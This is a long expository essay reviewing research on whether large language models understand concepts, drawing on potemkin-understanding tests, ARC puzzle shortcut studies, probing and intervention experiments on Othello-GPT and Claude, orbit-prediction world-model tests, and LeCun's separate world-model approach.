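The other approach is to look for the kind of rich processing that Block could not specify. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected. They contrast it with the view that a model only counts how often words follow one another, for example how often "dog" or "cat" comes after "The best pet is a". They describe three tiers of understanding, each linked to something researchers can look for inside a network.

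The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects many appearances of one thing. Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, and a feature is a pattern across those numbers that can be present more or less strongly. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for various descriptions of the bridge, in different languages, and for images of it, but was strongest only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

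Forcing the feature to a high value changed what Claude wrote, so the feature helps to produce the output and isn't just active whenever the bridge comes up. Beckmann and Queloz consider a further requirement, that a concept can be applied wrongly. They cite the argument that training gives a feature the job of representing the bridge, much as evolution gives the heart the job of pumping blood, so being active for the wrong thing counts as an error.

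State-of-the-world understanding, the second tier, connects concepts into facts. A model might complete "Michael Jordan is a" with "basketball player" only because it has often seen those words together. It has second-tier understanding if it answers by using a learned link between its representations of Jordan and of basketball players. Beckmann and Queloz also include keeping track of facts as they change, such as where an object is after someone in a story moves it.

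Principled understanding, the highest tier, replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. A network could memorise all 144 such sums, or it could learn a procedure that also works for sums missing from its training data. In a process called grokking, a network seems only to memorise for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new examples right. The network usually becomes simpler inside as this happens, as one would expect if a rule had replaced a list. Most of the evidence on grokking comes from small networks trained on narrow tasks, so it shows that training can produce such rules but not how often frontier models use them.

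Beckmann and Queloz stress that one model can contain all of these mechanisms together with memorised text and crude rules of thumb. A model might use a real procedure for one sum and a memorised answer for the next. It therefore makes more sense to ask what a model uses for a particular task than whether the model as a whole understands. This mixture would also explain how the same system can do advanced mathematics and make silly mistakes.

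The framework's most debatable term is "grasp". A railway map represents connections between stations but doesn't grasp them. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that a model uses its representations to produce its behaviour, while a map needs a reader. This difference gives defenders of the systems reply the kind of evidence they lacked in 1980. It won't persuade Searle's followers, who regard a feature as just another formal state, or those who think a representation must come from contact with the thing it represents. Beckmann and Queloz write of a "functional analogue" of conceptual understanding, which is a more modest claim than that models understand as people do.

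### What would count as evidence

The accounts call for different evidence, and some findings that would settle the matter on one account have no bearing on another.

| What understanding requires | Evidence that a model has it | Evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's causal powers (Chinese room) | A discovery that its hardware has the same powers; good answers don't count | Its behaviour comes entirely from running a program |
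| The right kind of processing (look-up machine) | It works out answers by general methods | It retrieves stored answers or relies on a bag of tricks |
| Words grounded in perception (dictionary) | It can recognise, sort and handle the things its words name | Its words connect only to other words |
| A link from words to speakers' intents (octopus) | Its training connects language to the world, and it gives useful replies in new situations | It trained only on text, and its replies become vague or useless when the situation is new |
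| Abilities | It explains, applies, transfers and corrects ideas on unfamiliar problems | Its success disappears when the wording or setting changes |
| Internal structure | Researchers find concepts, facts or rules inside it, and altering them changes its answers as predicted | Memorised text and surface patterns explain the same answers |

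## Tests that separate right answers from grasp of the idea

A model may reach a right answer through a shortcut, a surface pattern that works on a test, without grasping the idea behind it. To check for this, researchers keep the idea the same and change either the wording of the problem or what the model has to do with the idea.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned mathematics problems into templates that could produce many versions of one problem, differing only on the surface. These small differences affected the models' results, as Beger, Yi and Mitchell recount in *PotARCin* (2026). The finding applies to the models of October 2024, and current ones may behave differently. Passing such a test is also fairly weak evidence of understanding, because a shortcut can still work when the names and numbers change. Later studies have required models to use one idea in several ways.

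### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the reason exams work for people, which is that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions will expose the problem. But a model that can misunderstand haikus in ways no person would might pass those questions and still not understand haikus. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were elaborate façades with nothing behind them. In symbols, a model has it when

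f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

Here x is any text relevant to the concept, such as a definition or an example. The function f gives the model's verdict on whether x is valid, and f* gives the correct one. S is a "keystone", a smallest set of questions that a person could get entirely right only by understanding the concept. Any x that the model gets wrong despite answering every question in S correctly is a potemkin.

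The experiment tested whether models that correctly define a concept can also use it. It covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The seven models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. For classifying examples, the paper gives a failure rate of 55%, scaled so that 100% is equivalent to random guessing. Random yes-or-no guesses are wrong half the time, so the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples.

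In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When the researchers had it write in that scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme, but when they asked about the result, it correctly said that they did not rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and spot the mistake would normally pick another word. GPT-4o does not write a chain of thought before it replies, so it may have learned the rule but not checked its choice against it.

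The researchers also tested whether models were consistently wrong or contradicted themselves. Each model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged its own text in a separate query. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which had reasoning training, scored 0.04 and 0.03. That training may have helped, though some models without it also scored low, and R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks.

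Another test had models write new questions, answer them and grade the answers. A Claude model correctly stated that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but then graded that answer as wrong. Across all models, either the answer or the grade was wrong in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because a model can also approve its own mistakes. But the count includes grading slips like this one, where the model had already got the relationship right twice.

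### The same design with models of 2026

*PotARCin* applies the same design to puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 format. Besides producing the usual output grid, each model had to write a program that carries out the puzzle's rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Because *PotARCin* doesn't reuse the original 32 concepts, it can't show whether newer models still explain rhyme schemes that they fail to follow.

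| Model | Output grid, public puzzles | All five other uses, public puzzles | Output grid, new puzzles | All five other uses, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |

The 400 public puzzles come from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, which the models had probably seen in training. The researchers made the 50 new ones by hand.

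Some of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that passes each of five tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time if its failures are independent. A more direct measure of potemkin understanding is how often a model goes wrong on a puzzle for which it has written a correct program. Calculated from the paper's counts across the five models, these error rates on the public puzzles are 7% for judgements, 16% for invented pairs and 10% for backward solutions. On the new puzzles, they are 19%, 40% and 30%, from much smaller samples. The rates for the public puzzles are well below those in the 2025 study, though puzzles and rhyme schemes are too different for a close comparison.

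Even these errors don't necessarily show that the model failed to apply a rule it knew, because each test ran in a new context window and the model had to work out the rule again every time. The researchers also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tests. Running the five different tests once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while running one kind of test five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Most of the failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, though switching between different uses of a rule may add a little difficulty.

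More reasoning would probably raise the scores. The researchers mostly used low-effort settings because the design requires many runs. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tests on only 21.8% of the public puzzles with no thinking budget. All five models predate GPT-6 Astra.

Defining a concept was the easy part in the 2025 study, but with the puzzles, writing the rule as a program was among the hardest tasks, partly because the program had to pass many more checks. Another likely reason is that definitions of a sonnet are common in training text, while a new puzzle's rule isn't written down anywhere. Reciting a textbook definition is therefore particularly weak evidence that a model understands a concept.

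### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. ConceptARC, a 2023 set of puzzles in the ARC format, makes this easier to detect because it builds each puzzle around one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people solved 91% of them in the original study and GPT-4 solved 25%.

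*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 480 test grids. Each model had to state the rule as well as produce the output grid. The researchers judged by hand whether the rule expressed the intended idea, used a shortcut that fitted the examples, or didn't fit them at all.

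In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted every example but gave the wrong output on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude listed the least frequent colours in order of their numbers and took the second. This gave the right answer, although the numbers were arbitrary labels for colours.

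The results below are for medium reasoning effort with Python tools available. The last three columns are shares of the right answers only.

| Solver and format | Right answers | Intended rule | Shortcut | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
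| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

In text, o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but 27% of its right answers came with a shortcut or a wrong rule, compared with 7% for people. The human data come from the 2023 study and count first attempts only, which probably explains why people's accuracy is 73% here and not 91%. Nobody collected rules for people's wrong answers, and about 19% of the rules for their right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those unclassified rules were shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and excluding them gives 9%, but the true difference between o3 and people could be smaller than it looks.

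With images, the accuracy scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. Across all test grids, whether solved or not, o3 stated the rule for 40.0% but solved only 29.2%, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% but solved only 5.8%. The models often misread the size of the grid, so they could find the right rule and still get the details wrong.

A model may not have used the rule it states, though the stated rule matched the output grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. The stated rule can also change between attempts. When each model tried 48 of the test grids three times, its three rules fell into the same category in only about 55% of cases. The same model can therefore find the intended idea on one attempt and a shortcut on another, which fits Beckmann and Queloz's view that a model contains a mixture of mechanisms.

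Beger and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on GPT-5.2, using the public ARC-AGI puzzles. They replaced the digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "!" and "&", which left the logic of every puzzle unchanged. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The model's accuracy apparently depended partly on the familiar digits, although unusual symbols may also be harder for it to process. It still solved most of the puzzles it had solved before, so it can't have relied on the digits alone.

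*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) adds 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, for the same 16 concepts. The researchers tested models with published weights, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If the model had either a fully reliable rule or no rule for each puzzle, those two shares would be equal. If its successes were scattered at random across the grids, it would solve all ten in about 1% of puzzles. It seems to have had a fully reliable rule for some puzzles and a rule that worked only part of the time for many others. It was much better at finding the centre of something (83%) than at counting (33%) or telling same from different (36%).

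The three examples in each puzzle may be too few for the models to find the full rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the examples, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles with three examples each and 58% with 24. They also looked inside Qwen3.5-27B and found that it represented puzzles more similarly when they required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even if the rules were otherwise quite different. This is some evidence of an abstract idea inside the model, but they have not shown that the model uses it to solve the puzzles. Findings from a model with 27 billion weights may also not apply to the largest commercial ones.

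### Longer versions of the same puzzle

Making a puzzle longer adds steps without changing the idea. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disc can move at a time, and a larger disc can never go on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of discs, but n discs need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

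*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that shares four authors with *GSM-Symbolic*, used this and three other puzzles. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, allowing up to 64,000 tokens and taking 25 samples at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well or better. On medium ones, the chain of thought helped. On large ones, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model. The reasoning models wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an explicit solution method did not help, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in carrying out the steps. The paper concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

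Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short paper for which he gives Claude Opus most of the credit. His strongest objection is about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat and some combinations of people are forbidden. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one. That invalidates the results for those sizes but doesn't affect the other three puzzles.

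Lawsen's objection about output length explains less. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to write out the solution for 12 discs but not for 13. But most models failed before nine discs, which need only about 5,000 tokens, as Lawsen concedes. He suggests that models choose to stop early, and cites an output in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

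Accumulated errors could also produce a collapse. If each token is right 99.9% of the time, all 5,110 tokens of the solution for nine discs will be right only about 0.6% of the time. A model could therefore have learned the method and still almost never write out the nine-disc solution without a mistake. But this doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

Lawsen re-tested Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, but asked for a program that prints the moves instead of the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 reportedly did very well, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. The programs show that these models could state the method, but they may have recalled it from training, since the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses. The Apple study had tested whether models could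 follow the method, which the potemkin experiments found to be a different ability from stating it. The re-test therefore narrows the original conclusion to long, exact execution but doesn't refute it.

All the models in this exchange date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra has since finished nearly every game in ARC-AGI-3, whose games can take hundreds of moves. It saw the result of each move before choosing the next, which is easier than listing every move in advance. Even so, its success makes a general inability to plan over many steps unlikely.

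### Whether people make the same mistakes

People also misapply concepts they can define. A student may recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then fail to find a Pareto-optimal outcome in a simple game. If this is common, a gap between defining and using an idea doesn't distinguish models from people.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that giving one correct definition may be too easy a test. So they looked at concepts for which a model had also classified several examples correctly, and checked whether it classified ten more correctly. The extra requirement improved results only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since someone who gets 90% of such questions right has only a 35% chance of meeting it.

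"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" did not measure how well people do on the same tasks. It argues from examples that the models made mistakes no one who understood the concept would make. The argument is convincing for rhyme, but some of the other material looks hard for an ordinary person. Doctoral students in economics wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled Reddit posts for psychological biases. The paper's formal definition can't show whether people would avoid these mistakes, because it assumes that a person who answers the keystone questions correctly understands the concept.

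*PotARCin* has a similar gap, because it leaves a formal human study to future work. Two or three team members usually tried each new puzzle, and the researchers kept it if at least one found the right output grid. This doesn't show how many people would pass all five of the other tests. One result suggests that models and people share some misunderstandings. When models judged whether a pair of grids followed a rule, they were generally worst at rejecting wrong answers made by people. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of these answers, though the puzzles' designers had made some of the errors on purpose.

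The ConceptARC rules are the best evidence for a difference in kind. People mostly described objects and shapes, while models more often described cells, rows and numbers. However, the people saw coloured pictures and the models received grids of digits, so people couldn't sort shapes by colour code. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given the digits might use some of the same shortcuts, and that this is untested. They argue that a high score in this format doesn't show humanlike abstraction, and that holds whether or not people would use the same shortcuts.

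GPT-4o's failure with rhyme is harder to attribute to the format. People seldom explain a simple rule, break it straight away and then recognise the mistake when asked. The *PotARCin* results don't show whether newer models still fail this way, because those models had to work out an unfamiliar rule each time instead of following one they already knew.

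## Whether models build internal models of the world

Even when a model states the right rule, its answers alone can't show whether it used that rule. Researchers who have the weights can look inside the network for more direct evidence. They often look for a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict how some part of the world is arranged and changes. It can be as narrow as a blindfolded chess player's mental picture of the board, updated after every move. A player without that picture could play for a while by remembering which moves often follow which, but would eventually try to move a piece that was no longer there.

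### Reading activity and changing it

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read some quantity from them. To test whether a network keeps track of a chessboard, researchers can record its activations during many games and train a probe to identify what is on each square from them. If the probe is also right about new games, the activations must contain that information.

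Even when a probe can read information from a network's activations, the network may not use that information to produce its output. Activations carry a lot of information about the input, whether or not the network has learned anything. Even a network with random weights passes on enough for a probe to do better than guessing.

Researchers can intervene to test whether the network uses the information. They change the activations partway through the calculation so that they represent a different board, then let the remaining layers run. If the network now gives higher probability to moves that are legal on the altered board, its representation of the board must be helping to produce its moves.

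### Othello-GPT

Researchers first combined the two methods in this way on a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 and D6, without the rules or any sign that there was a board.

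After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. The researchers also trained a copy without any of the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02%, so memorisation alone does not explain the model's accuracy.

The best probe misread the state of 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe read a board with one disc flipped. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves and missed legal ones as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where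 the model can't have been recalling a game from its training.

One puzzle remained. A linear probe, which can only add up the activations with different weightings, misread at least 20% of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Li and colleagues had been looking for the wrong thing. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, and not as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe read up to 99.6% of the squares correctly. This way of representing the board is also convenient, because the same rule for legal moves then applies on every turn. To flip a disc, the researchers only had to add a vector to the activations:

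x′ = x + α · v

Here x is the list of activations, v is the direction the probe learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the change. This edit left an average of 0.10 errors.

The model's internal board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often arrived at the legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the model's moves at that stage, which suggests that it was using both the board and a cruder rule.

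Othello also provides an example of information that a network contains but doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a probe could read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of larger ones. But when the researchers edited the one-layer network's internal representation of the board, its moves did not change to match, as they did in a four-layer network.

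### Intermediate steps inside Claude

A frontier model is far larger than Othello-GPT, and nobody has a complete list of what it ought to represent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features influenced which others. Because the copy could be misleading, they tested its predictions by changing features in the real model.

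In one test, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, Claude answered Sacramento. Claude also used a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The path through Texas is an example of what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding.

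The researchers also tested whether Claude plans ahead when it writes poetry. Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it", and its line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the new line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The researchers also inserted a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases Claude ended the line with it. They found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

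To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from human-written text, while training had produced the actual procedure separately. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what it did, which matters for any test of understanding that relies on explanations.

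The last-digit feature was also active outside explicit sums, when Claude predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude had learned a piece of arithmetic that it could reuse in different contexts, although its overall method is odd.

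Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their examples show that such mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how common they are.

### Swapping one concept for another

Newer experiments on larger models give success rates. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated important tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They looked for representations that the model could put into words, including ones it never does. For each layer, they calculated

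J = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h ]

Here h is the activations at one token in that layer, and h_final is the activations in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction is how much a small change in h changes h_final, and E averages this over many positions in a thousand prompts. The researchers used J to get a direction in the activations for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to write "spider" at some point.

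They then swapped two concepts by measuring how strongly each concept's direction was present in the activations and exchanging the two amounts, leaving everything else in the activations unchanged.

| Task | Swap | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Write a line to rhyme with "night" | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
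| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | English "big" → "long" | Chinese for "big" | Chinese for "long" |
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. In 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8" and that the swap changes the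 answer directly.

The researchers also tested whether different tasks draw on the same representation. The same swap, replacing France with China in Claude's internal representation, changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Many of the failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction.

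The last row of the table shows that the swap had no effect on how Claude continued the passage, and Claude could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. Claude must therefore have represented the language in some other form for those tasks. The representation Claude uses to answer questions about a text is apparently separate from whatever keeps its writing in the right language.

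These experiments also show that a probe alone can be misleading, because most of what it picks up may have little effect on the model's answer. The researchers averaged the activations from many prompts that implied the same concept, a common way of making a probe. Only about 10–15% of the variation in the result lay along the token directions, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the token directions from changing as a consequence.

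All this is Anthropic's research on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the interventions on Claude without its weights. Anthropic did invite outside experts to comment, as it describes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They included the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that the term "workspace" comes from. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache mention that the work changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and their evidence about its reasoning doesn't depend on the answer.

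### Good predictions from the wrong laws

The best-known evidence against internal world models comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a model that has learned to predict orbits has also learned the force law that explains them. The paper compares this with the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force law that also applies to problems Kepler's ellipses can't solve.

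They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were nearly perfect, even for solar systems it had never seen. To find out what it had learned, they used an "inductive bias probe", which trains the network a little further on a new task with very few examples and examines how it fills in the rest. The probes described above read activations, but this one doesn't. Many possible rules fit any small set of examples, so the rule the network applies reveals its assumptions.

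The idea is easiest to see in a game. Suppose researchers give every Othello position a random label of 0 or 1, then train a network on the labels of a few game records. If the network thinks in terms of boards, it should give the same label to two records that lead to the same board, even if the moves came in a different order. It should also be able to give different labels to different boards. Repeating this with many random labellings yields two scores:

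R = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Here x and x′ are game records, φ(x) is the board that x leads to, m(x) is the label the network predicts, and P is a probability. On the paper's scale, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative network's. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned to predict legal Othello moves scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves had therefore not made the network any more likely to use the board in a new task.

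The networks seemed to have learned only as much as their original task required. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Networks that scored better on the probe also did better at new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which colour has more discs.

For the planets, the network's assumptions did not match Newton's theory either. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and used a program to find the formula that best described its predictions. The correct formula is

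F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. In five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

Part of this test seems too strict, because a network can predict an orbit by continuing an ellipse, without representing force. Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton's law of gravitation, would have failed it too. But a network that had represented masses and distances cleanly should have been able to learn the force from examples, and this one did not.

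*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network started with no information that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. Even after training, its internal map of space was poor, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Because the network represented distance poorly, it had little chance of finding a law based on distance.

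Giving the network plain numbers fixed the map, and adding noise to the training data stopped small errors from building up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues also limited it to the last few positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve and instead developed representations of Newtonian force. This kind of network can therefore learn the deeper law, but Liu and colleagues chose that limit already knowing that the next position depends only on the recent past. The new data were also simpler, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the network did not have to work out how mass affects the force.

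*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) raises a related worry by comparing tiny networks that draw the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others in the usual way to reproduce those pictures. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth and leave the rest intact. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that didn't match its parts. The researchers call the trained network's internal organisation a fractured, entangled representation, and they suggest that large models may have the same problem. These tiny networks can't show whether that is true, but they do show that identical output can come from very different internal organisation.

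### How much the two sides disagree

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because a representation learned for one purpose may be hard to use for another. Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to choose moves, but a similar network doesn't automatically use its board representation when it learns something new. Critics are looking for a single coherent theory that the model applies everywhere, while the intervention experiments test only whether a representation affects the answer to a particular question.

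Claude seems to be somewhere between having a world model and having a set of unrelated tricks. It uses the same representation of a country to answer several kinds of question, which unrelated tricks wouldn't allow. Yet the swaps often fail, its addition combines an estimate with a memorised table, and it uses one mechanism to name a language and another to keep to it. The swap experiments also used familiar questions, so they don't show that Claude would rely on the same representations when learning something new, as the inductive bias probe requires.

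Neither side can safely generalise from small networks to frontier models. The orbit model was trained only on coordinates, while a frontier model is trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law. The orbit model's failure is therefore not evidence that Claude or GPT-6 Astra lacks the law, though it does show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good underlying theory. Othello-GPT shows that training on sequences can produce a world model, but a game with 60 possible moves and exact rules is an unusually easy case.

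### LeCun's case for separate world models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, thinks that better language models won't solve this problem. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that intelligence requires a model that predicts how the world will change, and that developers should train one for that purpose. He founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, in 2026 to build such systems. Their central part is a function

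sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

in which sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is an action and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. A robot with a good f can compare the likely results of pushing a cup and lifting it before it does either. In LeCun's design, one network compresses a video frame into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the list for a later frame. The system doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details that don't matter.

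This approach has had some success. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's design, can control robots in surroundings it wasn't trained on. Since February 2026, the driverless-car company Waymo has used a different kind of world model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, to simulate rare dangers such as tornadoes. But training on video doesn't guarantee that a model understands physics either. The IntPhys 2 test uses pairs of videos, one of which breaks a physical law. People score close to 100% on it, while V-JEPA 2 did little better than chance under many conditions.

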